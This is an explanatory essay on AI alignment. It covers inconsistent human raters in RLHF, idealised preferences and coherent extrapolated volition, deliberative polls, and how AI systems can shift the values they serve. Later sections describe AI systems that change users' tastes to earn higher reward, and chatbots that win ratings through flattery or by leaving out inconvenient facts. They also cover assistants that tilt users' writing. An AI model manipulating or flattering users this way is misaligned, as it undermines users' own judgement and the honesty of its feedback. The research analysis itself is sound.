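More recent work looks for evidence of how strongly raters feel, such as how inconsistently they choose. In the first example, everyone always picked the answer they valued more. Suppose instead that each rater sometimes picks the other answer, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model applied to her own values. The 60% who barely prefer A would then pick it only 52% of the time, and the 40% who prefer B would pick A 27% of the time. A would win 42% of all comparisons, so the fitted reward would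 favour B, as the average does. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) studies raters of this kind and proves limits on how far various training methods can fall short of the best average value. These limits are reassuring only if inconsistent choices reflect weak preferences. If raters waver because they are tired, or choose consistently out of habit, their consistency is not a reliable measure of how strongly they feel.

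Response time is a second source of evidence about how strongly raters prefer an answer. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses a psychological model in which a person gathers evidence for each option until she has enough to answer, so a large difference in value leads to a quick choice. If the raters who chose A hesitated and those who chose B answered at once, this would suggest that B's supporters cared more. The method assumes that all raters need the same amount of evidence before they answer, so a rater who is slow because she is careful would appear to have a weak preference.

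Collecting full rankings would help developers identify groups of raters with different preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that comparisons of two answers cannot identify these groups, and that rankings of three or more are necessary. Suppose half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every comparison of two answers then splits evenly, as it would if everyone picked at random. Full rankings would reveal the two groups, because every rater puts B second.

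Another proposal, described in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), changes the training objective by reweighting the comparisons so that the learned rewards follow the majority whenever majority preferences form a consistent ranking. The paper also cites a proof that, as the pool of raters grows, majority preferences almost certainly contain a cycle, which no single set of rewards can represent. How often cycles occur in practice must depend on how much the raters agree, since raters who all share one ranking never produce a cycle.

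These remedies can favour different answers. In the example with three answers, a majority prefers A to both rivals, so the reweighted objective would put A first. Using response times would favour B if the people who cannot afford care answered quickly. Developers cannot determine from the ratings whether a majority with a mild preference should prevail over a minority with a lot at stake, so they have to decide this before choosing a remedy.

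### Raters who disagree with themselves

All these methods assume that a rating reflects a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that it often may not. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They looked for cases in which one person had scored the same or very similar material more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, 136 of 683 such pairs (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a request is, they identified three pairs of requests that had the same meaning but different wording, and scores within a pair differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

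The causes seem to vary. In 44 of the PRISM cases, people rated exactly the same answer to the same prompt, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of these the person had no real preference. For example, someone scored the same polite reply to “Hello” at 10, 50 and 100. In another 14, the person seemed to have formed a view on the spot, as when someone scored a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time. Because the researchers picked these cases for their inconsistency, the proportions do not show how common either cause is among ratings in general. Inattention may explain some of the rest, although people who had passed attention checks also gave inconsistent ratings.

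Removing inconsistent raters can change the result considerably. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, and filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. But filtering for consistency may simply select severe raters, since someone who scores every request near 100 has no room to be inconsistent. The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces better reward models.

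A small test suggests that people's choices between two answers can change within days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten people compared the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. When they had first called one answer only slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 comparisons (59%). With so few cases, that rate can't be distinguished from chance.

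An agreement rate of 68% has at least two explanations. People may have a settled preference about every pair and report it correctly 80% of the time. Two reports would then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and the majority of five reports would be right 94% of the time. Or people may have a firm preference about 36% of the pairs and pick at random for the rest, which gives 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. In that case, asking again would reveal nothing about the other 64%, because people have no preference about those pairs. A third session would not separate the two explanations, since both predict three matching answers 52% of the time. Over five sessions, the first explanation predicts five matching answers in 33% of cases and the second in 40%, so a researcher would need many repeated comparisons to tell them apart.

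*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* deals with the unstable comparisons by testing models only on pairs where people called one answer much better. This makes sense if slight preferences are mostly noise. But in the example of the two answers about ageing parents, it would remove the 60% who slightly prefer encouragement and keep only those who need financial help, so B would win every remaining comparison. If Mara were the rater, it would discard everything she said on days when she had slept.

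## Whether reflection would give a single answer

Perhaps Mara favours each option only slightly, and changes her mind, because she has not thought enough. Many philosophers and AI researchers would therefore aim at her idealised preferences, what she would want if she were better informed and had reflected more. It would then not matter that she favours the care home after seeing a price list and the spare room after seeing a family photograph. If she had visited the home, slept properly and talked to her parent, she might firmly favour one of them. But this gives an assistant a single target only if her reflection would end in a single answer.

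### Advisers who know more

In the 1980s the philosopher Peter Railton proposed that something is good for a person if a fully informed, clear-thinking version of that person would want the actual person to want it. He imagined Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill abroad and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would be hard on his stomach, so his better-informed self would want him to want clear fluids instead. The ideal self gives advice suited to the actual person's situation, so a Mara who knew everything about care homes would still want the real Mara to visit one, even though she would have no reason to go herself.

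Michael Smith gave a similar account of reasons for action in *The Moral Problem* (1994). On his account, Mara has reason to do what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational, meaning that she had no false beliefs, all the relevant true ones, and a coherent and well-supported set of desires. Smith also claimed, more boldly, that fully rational people would all want the same things for the same circumstances.

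These theories deal well with some of Mara's inconsistencies. If she rejects visiting carers only because she has not heard of a subsidy, her informed self will correct her. But requiring a fully rational Mara to have coherent desires does not show that she could reach only one coherent set.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied the idea to a future AI system far more capable than people. He proposed that the system first work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would follow his request without helping him.

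Yudkowsky names three problems in predicting what Fred would want when the question is less simple. "Spread" means several predictions are possible. "Muddle" means Fred's wishes contradict each other, as when he wants a banana only if he doesn't get one. "Distance" means how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now.

Where people's extrapolated wishes conflict, Yudkowsky's scheme would consider how strong and clear the wishes are, as well as how many people hold them. A weak, muddled preference among 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one among 10%. The system would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If its prediction of people's wishes became too chaotic, it would stop or ask its programmers rather than guess. Yudkowsky was revising these rules as he wrote. He came to see the scheme as a starting point for finding out what procedure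 people would want instead, and thought most rules about compromise could wait until then.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, recommends it only for developers who are extremely confident that they can align a system with a complicated target. The system should act where extrapolated people agree and leave other matters alone. For example, nearly everyone might want the system to stop a machine from killing them, but disagree about pizza toppings. If one person's preferences among toppings are circular, the system could let her pick from all the toppings at once, or just make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. If the system found no agreement about anything, the developers should suspect that their definition of extrapolation is wrong.

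This is a reasonable answer for pizza, but people can also disagree about questions that somebody has to settle. Mara and her brother may still disagree after reflection about where their parent should live, and someone has to decide. The system could leave the decision to them, but then whoever has the spare room or the money would have more say.

The result also depends on what happens if people cannot agree. Suppose that representatives of everyone's extrapolated wishes bargain over the future, and that a random person gains total control if they fail. Suppose also that 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. If the other 99% all want that best future, the expected value of failure for them is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. This is slightly worse than getting nothing, so they would do better to give the 1%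 all the resources in return for not creating the hell. A 2023 addition to Arbital's page credits this point to Thomas Cederborg and accepts it as a sufficient reason not to bargain with random control as the fallback.

### Comparing lives that change the judge

In the mid-1990s the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued that no single adviser could make the comparisons that ideal-adviser theories require. Suppose Mara's adviser has to compare a decade of looking after her parent with a decade of keeping her job. Descriptions may not be enough, because part of what matters is how each life feels to the person living it, so the adviser may need to experience both. But either life could change the standards she uses to compare them. She might value closeness above everything else after ten years as a carer, but find it stifling after ten years at work.

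Sobel considered an adviser who experiences the lives one after another, and one who forgets each life before starting the next and remembers them all at the end. The first adviser remembers one life while living the next one, so she does not experience the next one as Mara would. The second adviser still has to compare her memories with some temperament, and each life would have given her a different one. Rosati added that an adviser able to appreciate every possible life might be so unlike Mara that Mara would have no reason to care what she recommends.

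A defender of ideal advisers can reply that the adviser needs to know only enough for the decision at hand. People already listen to friends who have tried both options, even though the experience changed those friends. Mara could also consult two advisers, one from each life. If both tell her not to leave her parent alone, their different temperaments do not matter. If each adviser recommends her own life, Mara has learned what the choice involves, but her ranking may still have a gap that more facts would not close. The reply therefore defends ideal advice for many decisions, but not the claim that it always gives one answer.

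### Which reflection counts

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a more general problem. "Better informed and more reflective" describes many processes, and nobody has a separate record of Mara's values to show which process preserves them. If her values are whatever the right process produces, developers cannot identify that process by checking whether it preserves her values.

They might define the process without reference to her attitudes, for example by giving her all the facts. But a being that could hold all the facts would be nothing like her. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, which urges him to build intricate machines when he could make a world of happy puppies instead. It can explain the machines' value only by loosely comparing it to happiness and abstract jazz. It is unclear whether the larger mind has seen something he missed or has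 developed values alien to his.

Mara could also choose the process herself. She might trust a long conversation with her friend more than a week alone with her grandmother's letters. But she may be as divided about how to reflect as about where her parent should live, and she could choose badly. Deferring to the process she would choose after reflecting would not help, because we would still have to decide how she should reflect before choosing. Her approval of the process afterwards would not be enough either, since the hypnotist who gave her a wish could also make her approve of hypnosis.

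Carlsmith gives the best reply to his own objection. He points out that many useful concepts have vague boundaries, and that different processes of reflection might agree on a great deal. Hardly any plausible version of him would devote its life to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake, even if those versions disagree about much else. An assistant could likewise treat a recommendation as secure if Mara would reach it through several processes that she trusts. Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves are possible advisers rather than authorities, and that a person must choose how far to follow them. If he is right, some of what Mara will value does not exist yet, so an assistant cannot discover it.

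### Three claims and six orders

Reflection can have several end points even if Mara uses one method throughout and learns the same facts each time. Suppose she is inclined to accept these claims:

1. It would be wrong for her to put her parent in a care home instead of taking her parent in.
2. It would not be wrong for her brother to do so.
3. There is no morally relevant difference between her and her brother.

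Any two of these claims rule out the third. Suppose Mara examines them one at a time, keeps each claim that fits what she has already accepted, and rejects the one that doesn't. She will always keep the first two she examines and give up the last. There are six possible orders, which lead to three end points:

| Orders of reflection | Claim she gives up | What she concludes |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 or 2, 1, 3 | 3 | The duty falls on her but not on her brother |
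| 1, 3, 2 or 3, 1, 2 | 2 | The duty falls on both of them |
| 2, 3, 1 or 3, 2, 1 | 1 | The duty falls on neither of them |

All three end points are consistent, and Mara can defend whichever one she reaches by pointing to the two claims she kept. An assistant that chose which claim to raise last would determine her conclusion.

A better way to reflect would be to consider all three claims together and give up the one with the least support. If Mara were 90% confident in the first claim, 60% in the second and 80% in the third, she would give up the second whatever order she had met them in, provided that her confidence did not itself depend on the order. But if she spends an evening defending the first claim, she may end up more confident in it than if she had started with the third. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2012 that the order in which professional philosophers read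 moral dilemmas affected both their judgements and the general principles they later endorsed, so training does not seem to remove the problem.

Some things also stay the same in all six orders. None of Mara's conclusions implies that anyone may abandon her parent. An assistant could take her through the claims in several orders and treat as settled only what holds in all of them. She would then have to decide the rest, knowing that a different order could have led her to a different answer.

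### Concepts that stop fitting

In *Go west, young man!*, Stuart Armstrong (2020) argues that people form preferences about the concepts in their mental picture of the world, and that these concepts can break down in unfamiliar situations. In his example, a dying parent gives a child an incomplete map, a compass and the instruction to go west. The goal seems clear at first, but as the child nears the edge of the map, it becomes less and less clear what would count as obeying. The compass does not point exactly to true north, the parent associated the west with adventure and riches, and neither of them knows that the world is round.

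Mara's grandmother taught her to keep a parent at home. Suppose her parent develops dementia, no longer recognises the house and is calm only among the nurses who visit. Mara could decide that "home" means the building, the family, or wherever her parent feels safe. Learning more about the illness would help her predict the result of each choice, but she might still not know which meaning of "home" is the right one for her grandmother's rule.

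People extend concepts to new situations, and often see one extension as better than another. They can ask what a rule was for, as Mara might when she remembers that her grandmother wanted old people to have company. Armstrong accepts that such analysis can help, but points out that it discards part of the original value. Someone who learned that sick people deserve sympathy may have held that as a rule in its own right, not as an example of a general principle against pointless harm. If an analyst replaces the rule with the principle, she may lose something she cared about. Armstrong doesn't conclude that the task is hopeless, and suggests practising on values such as purity, which he finds incoherent and mostly doesn't share. He suggests this because he suspects that his own values would look just as incoherent in strange enough situations.

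Armstrong has also worried that a series of changes could lead to an abhorrent result even if the person endorsed every step. Suppose Mara lets an assistant answer her parent's calls when she is at work. Her parent enjoys the calls, so she starts to care more about her parent's contentment and less about making the calls herself. She then lets the assistant use her voice. Eventually she sees no point in visiting, and her parent spends the last years of life talking to an imitation of her. She approved of each step, but the outcome would have appalled her at the start. If each step preserved 95% of what she cared about just before it, 50 steps would preserve only about 8%.

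Yudkowsky replies to this kind of worry that a good future would also appal us. Much about the America of 2000 would have horrified Americans in 1800, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Our horror at where reflection ends up is therefore weak evidence that it has gone wrong. But the example doesn't help anyone tell moral progress from corruption in advance, because corrupted people would also see their former selves as backward.

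Yudkowsky considers a "Last Judge" who could only approve or reject the predicted outcome. He would also give people's distant future selves more power to forbid things than to demand them. A developer could also require each step to make sense to the person who started, not only to the person one step earlier. This requirement would have protected Mara's parent, but it would also have let the people of 1800 block changes that most people now welcome. Stronger checks prevent more bad end points but also preserve more of today's mistakes.

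### What deliberation does to real opinions

Researchers cannot observe an ideally informed Mara, but they can observe ordinary people thinking harder than usual. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of people and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree, and then answer the same survey again in confidence. They do not have to vote or reach a shared decision, which reduces the pressure to go along with the group.

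*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without taking part. Participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 proposals as extremely polarised. On each of these, at least 15% of Democrats and at least 15% of Republicans started at opposite ends of the scale, and most people in each party who took a side leaned towards their party's extreme.

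According to Stanford News (2021), the parties moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals, significantly so on 19, while the control group changed little. The average ratings on four proposals show how much the results varied:

| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3, 2.4 | 7.1, 4.7 |
| Continue protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.7, 9.3 | 4.6, 6.1 |
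| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1, 7.9 | 3.5, 3.0 |
| Expand oil and gas production | 3.9, 3.2 | 7.0, 6.5 |

The average gap between the parties on the five polarised immigration proposals fell by a third, from 3.8 points to 2.5. On the six environmental proposals it fell by only a tenth, from 4.1 to 3.7, and on the last two in the table it did not narrow. On refugees, the gap narrowed even though Democrats moved further from the Republicans' original position, because Republicans moved more than twice as far in the same direction. Participants may have been responding to better arguments, but the averages would look the same if the discussions had favoured one side.

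Comparing whole parties with the control group gives better evidence that deliberation changed opinions than the movement among people with extreme views does. Republicans who had rated the refugee proposal at 10 gave it 6.5 on average afterwards, but people at the end of a scale can move only inwards, and random error would have brought some of them back towards the middle even without deliberation.

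Ideal-adviser theories rely mainly on information, but information alone may not change people's opinions much. Fishkin and colleagues note that in earlier deliberative polls that separated the parts of the process, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. Discussion seems to matter, and a discussion depends on who takes part. A theory that refers to what Mara would want "after reflection" therefore needs to specify whom she talks to as well as what she reads.

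The new opinions also seem to have faded. PolicyEd (2022), an educational site, describes the moderation as a short-run effect and asks readers why participants "ultimately went back to their old views". For *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed both groups again about a year after the weekend. They found lasting differences in how people intended to vote and actually voted, which they attribute to increased political engagement. People can therefore stay more engaged in politics without keeping every opinion they formed at the event.

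CDDRL's *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues* introduces a later poll in the same series, on reforms to American democracy. Republican support for letting citizens register to vote online rose from 30% to 48% over the weekend, but three months later it was down to 38%, a loss of more than half the gain.

Fading does not prove that the opinions people held on the Sunday were worse. Participants went home to their usual news and friends, and an idealiser could say that the weekend had brought them closer to what they really wanted. Someone else could say that the weekend was the unusual influence and that people recovered their own views afterwards. Survey results cannot settle this dispute, because it is about which conditions deserve authority.

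The polls show that opponents can move closer after reflection and still disagree. A weekend is too short to tell whether their opinions would eventually converge, and Americans from two parties have far more in common with each other than people across the world do. Organisers could test path dependence by giving similar groups the same arguments in different orders. If the groups reached different opinions, a developer would have to treat the deliberated opinion as one of several that the same people might have formed.

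### What convergence would mean

Whether a failure to converge matters depends partly on what makes moral claims true. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. In the strong form that Joe Carlsmith describes in *The despair of normative realism bot*, such claims need facts beyond those of the natural world. If reflection is sensitive to the moral facts, realists can expect people to converge for the same reason that careful measurements of one object do. If people did not converge, a realist could conclude that some of them had reasoned badly, or that reflection is a poor way to discover moral facts. The right answer would still exist, but idealised preferences would be unreliable evidence of it. Convergence would not prove that people were right either, since a shared bias, such as one produced by evolution, would also make them agree.

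Constructivists hold that moral truths result from a suitable procedure of reasoning or agreement, so for them reflection does more than provide evidence about those truths. They disagree about how much the procedure settles. Followers of Kant, such as Christine Korsgaard, argue that anyone who acts for reasons is committed to certain moral principles. They predict that people who reason correctly will converge on those principles, and a lasting failure to converge among such people would count heavily against their view. Sharon Street instead starts from whatever a particular person already values. On her view, we should expect people to converge only as far as their starting values lead them to, and two people who reflected perfectly could have different reasons for action. If Mara's starting values led to three end points, there might be no fact about which was right for her.

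Relativists hold that moral claims are true only relative to some standard, such as that of a culture. They expect people who share a standard to agree more than people who don't, so persistent disagreement between cultures would not surprise them. Disagreement within a culture would suggest that its members share less of a standard than they thought. Worldwide agreement would not refute relativism either, because people might have similar needs or have influenced each other.

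Michael Smith's theory depends on convergence more than most do. He understands moral facts in terms of what all fully rational people would want, so if their desires would not converge, there would be no moral facts of the kind he describes. The deliberative polls are far from testing whether they would, because almost any of these theories would predict partial agreement after a weekend of deliberation.

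The theories would still give a developer different reasons for caution. Suppose Mara and her brother both reflect for years, and she concludes that their parent should live with one of them, while he concludes that the care home is acceptable. A realist would say that at most one of them is right, so an assistant should stay uncertain and keep its advice open to correction. Street could say that each is right about their own reasons, and a relativist would ask whose standards apply. On either of the last two views, more reflection might never settle where the parent should live, and the siblings would need a fair way to decide while they disagreed.

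## AI systems as an influence on the values they serve

Mara may do much of her reflecting in conversation with the assistant that must act on her conclusions. If its developers judge it by her satisfaction, it can succeed either by giving her what she wants or by changing what she wants into something easier to provide.

Suppose an app can show Mara either news or short clips that make people angry. She rates the news 6 out of 10 and the clips 2. Watching the news would not change her tastes, but after a month of clips she would rate the clips 9 and the news 3. By her present tastes, the app should show her the news. If we instead judge each choice by the tastes it would leave her with, the clips score 9 and the news 6, so the app should show her the clips. A developer who surveyed users after a month of clips would conclude that the clips had been the right choice, and Mara would sincerely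 agree.

### Which tastes should do the judging

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes such cases formally. In the usual model, a system observes the state of the world, acts, and receives a reward according to one fixed rule. In the paper's model, the system's actions can also change the person's cognitive state, *θ*, which includes anything that affects her evaluations, such as her beliefs and moods. Each *θ* has its own reward function, so the same month of clips can be worth 2 under one *θ* and 9 under another.

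If one course of action is best under every *θ* that Mara could reach, the developer can choose it. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous. The app is an example, because her present tastes favour news every month and her changed tastes favour clips every month. Treating her tastes as another fact about the world does not resolve the ambiguity, since somebody still has to decide which tastes to judge the outcomes by.

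Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a developer might choose. The table applies them to three months of using the app. It assumes that Mara would keep reading the news without the app and that a month of reading news would restore her old tastes.

| Objective | Tastes that judge each month | What the app shows |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has at the time | Clips, by 20 to 18 |
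| Final reward | Those she ends up with | Clips, by 27 to 18 |
| Initial reward | Those she started with | News, by 18 to 6 |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the app | News, by 18 to 6 |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at the time, but the app may not alter how they develop | News |
| Myopic reward | Those she has at the time, looking one month ahead | News, by 6 to 2 |
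| Privileged reward | Those the developer considers correct | Whatever those tastes favour |
| ParetoUD | All those she could reach, none of which may rate the app worse than no app | News |

Under real-time reward, the clips earn 2 in the first month and 9 in each of the next two. The switch loses 4 points in the first month and gains 3 in each later month, so the total is higher from the third month on. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, when a change in tastes cannot be undone, a system that looks far enough ahead will cause it if the best long-run average reward is higher under the new tastes than under the old ones. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time come close to maximising real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

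Shortening the system's planning horizon would protect Mara from the clips, but not from clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click today but makes her trust the site less later, so a system that doesn't account for later effects will keep showing her such headlines.

Final reward resembles how companies train chatbots on human ratings. A rater judges an answer after reading it, so an answer can get a high rating by changing the rater's mind through flattery, an authoritative tone or the omission of inconvenient facts.

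Under initial reward, the outcome depends on when the developer records Mara's tastes. If the developer did so after her month of clips, the app would keep showing them, and would try to restore her taste for them if she lost it. Serving someone's initial tastes can also cause them to lose those tastes. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it once he became one. A system that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he became. The same can happen under natural shifts reward and privileged reward. Carroll and colleagues count Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition as a privileged reward, because it lets one idealised set of preferences override all others.

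Five of the objectives favour the news, which seems right. But the same numbers could describe a choice between watching television and practising the violin. Mara rates television 6 and practice 2, but after a month of practice she would rate practice 9. The five objectives that protected her from the clips would now keep her watching television. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, where changing the story but not the mathematics can make an influence look welcome instead of sinister.

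ParetoUD does allow some influence. If Mara rated documentaries 7 with her present tastes and 4 with her changed ones, they would rate higher than the news in both cases, and the app could show them. It could also include one month of clips in every six, as long as the other five were documentaries. That schedule would score 37 points by her present tastes, compared with 36 for six months of news. But the app could not replace television with the violin, because that would be worse by her present tastes.

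Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers must either restrict a system to assistance that no version of the person would regret, which may mean doing nothing, or judge which influences are acceptable. Better measurement would not remove this choice, because the researchers already assume that the developer knows all of a person's possible tastes and how they change. Their examples are small and invented, so they prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would.

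### How far AI can move an opinion

How much this matters depends on how strongly AI systems influence people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders. In three of its four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic.

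The AI systems moved agreement by about 13 points compared with the control group. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. Professional canvassers moved it by 6.9 points, and ordinary people recruited online by 4.7. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

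AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters mainly because it said more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false.

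This result suggests that much of the effect came through changes in beliefs. Someone who changes her view of a policy after hearing 37 claims about it, roughly the average for unrestricted AI, may be applying her existing values to new information. False claims could also mislead her without changing those values.

Most of the effect had faded five to ten months later, when Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 of the participants rate the proposals again. Among them, AI had originally moved agreement by 12.9 points, and 1.9 points remained. For human persuaders, the effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised about 15 pence more per person than professional canvassers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to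 donate.

These experiments show what AI can do when someone instructs it to persuade people who are paid to talk to it. Mara's assistant may have no such instruction, but she might talk to it every day. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the consequences may depend on how often people have such conversations. The small effect that remains after one conversation therefore doesn't show how large the effect of a year of them would be.

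### Finishing someone's sentences

An assistant can influence Mara's opinion just by suggesting what she might write. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports an experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. People whose writing assistant favoured one side were twice as likely as people without an assistant to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

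*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examines how this happens, using the same question and another one-sided assistant. The researchers analysed records of 1,291 writing sessions and interviewed 19 writers, who watched replays of their own sessions straight after writing. The assistant offered a suggestion whenever a writer paused for about two seconds, often before the writer had finished thinking. Writers then shifted from producing their own ideas to judging the assistant's, and built on those they accepted. They felt fully in control because they could always edit the text.

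Seeing suggestions on a topic also strongly predicted that the topic would appear in the final essay, even after allowing for suggested text that writers had accepted. Part of that link may run the other way, since the assistant based its suggestions on what the writer had already typed. But the interviews make it plausible that the suggestions influenced what people wrote about. Suppose Mara is writing to her brother and is about to mention the spare room. She pauses after "I think the best thing would be", and the assistant suggests a sentence about trained nurses. The sentence is true, so she accepts it and adds two more about nurses instead of mentioning the room.

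An assistant can also alter an opinion that its user has already written down. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) tested this by having nine language models write new social media posts based on ones people had written. One model, gemma-3-12b-it, systematically made posts about feminism more favourable than the originals. The test imitates features that platforms such as LinkedIn already offer, but it measures changes in the texts, not in their readers. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) focuses on how readers perceive the writers. If an assistant tilts many people's posts in one direction, readers may misjudge what others think, as the Saudi men did about women's work, even if nobody has changed their mind.

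Flattery is harder to classify because it can make people more certain of an opinion without changing the opinion itself. An experiment therefore has to measure opinions and confidence separately, as well as how much people like the assistant. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) does this. In its first study, each participant discusses three topics with one of four AI personas, and the researchers look for changes in all three measures. In its second study, people get feedback on their own writing, where praise could keep them from improving the draft. If Mara's assistant praises whichever plan she mentions, she may rate the assistant highly and enter each conversation with her brother more confident than she should be.

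### Loops between people and models

A feedback loop arises when a system influences people and then learns from what they say or do. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* tested the first step, the system's influence on people, in a laboratory. Participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their own answer about 33% of the time when the system disagreed with them, but only 0.3% of the time when it agreed. Practice had already removed the small bias participants started with, but their own judgements became more biased as they interacted with the system. Judging faces is very different from making a moral decision, such as what one owes a parent, but it allows researchers to measure the error exactly.

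Simulations can run the loop for longer, but their results depend heavily on how quickly opinions return to their starting point. Suppose average support for public home care is 50 out of 100. An assistant rewrites people's posts to sound 5 points more favourable, and each month readers move a fifth of the way towards what they read. Support rises by 1 point a month, reaching 70 after 20 months. If opinions also move a tenth of the way back to their starting point each month, support levels off at 60, and if they move halfway back, it levels off at 52.

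The follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues gives a rough idea of the recovery rate. The effect fell from 12.9 to 1.9 points over ten months. If it faded at a steady rate, it shrank by about 17% a month, and recovery at that rate would stop the rise at about 6 points. But the two measurements are also consistent with most of the effect fading within days and the rest being permanent, in which case support would keep rising slowly.

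Field data come mostly from older technology. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what people saw shifted the emotions they expressed. In another experiment, before the 2018 American election, people who gave up Facebook followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Both studies show that a platform can affect people outside the laboratory. Neither isolates a feedback loop, and the second removed friends' posts along with the algorithm that ranked them. The paper also cites research in which generative AI tools improved individuals' creative work but made the results less diverse. This finding is closer to the worry that everyone's opinions will come to sound alike, though it concerns creative work rather than moral opinion.

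### A test for legitimate influence

Even an assistant that only answers questions changes what Mara knows and notices, so a ban on all influence would rule out assistants altogether. Kanwal and Tran therefore look for limits on influence. They object that ParetoUD would probably often recommend inaction. In their proposal, a system serves its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

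- Inner coherence: the system may not cause too much conflict between her immediate wants, her goals, her identity and her values.
- Reflective endorsement: looking back at the end, she must not be too dissatisfied with how things went.
- Bounded influence: her preferences may not move too far from where they would have gone under some baseline.
- Epistemic integrity: factual errors that affect her preferences may not grow.
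- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it must keep her options open.

A reasonable test of these constraints is whether they allow a good teacher's influence and rule out a manipulative advertiser's. Suppose the teacher teaches pupils to love difficult novels, and a care home advertises with a picture of a well-rested daughter.

A test of inner coherence can count against the teacher, since a pupil who discovers literature may come into conflict with a family that wants her to leave school. It can also count against Mara's assistant for pointing out that she expects more of herself than of her brother. The advertisement might pass easily, because it presents the night's sleep Mara wants as what a loving daughter would choose.

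Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because both judge an influence by the values a person holds after it. Mara would endorse her month of clips afterwards, and a hypnotist's victim may endorse the hypnosis. Kanwal and Tran rely on the other constraints to exclude such cases.

Bounded influence adds up the distance between a person's preferences and the baseline over time, so lasting changes count for more than brief ones. If the teacher shifts a pupil's tastes by 1 unit for ten years, the total, counted monthly, is 120. If an advertisement shifts Mara's preferences by 10 units for one month, the total is only 10. A separate cap on the distance at any one time could rule out the advertisement, but the total would still penalise the teacher for teaching something that lasted. Kanwal and Tran allow the baseline to vary, and suggest comparing an AI system in education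 with a human tutor. The teacher would then pass, but so might the care home if the baseline were ordinary advertising.

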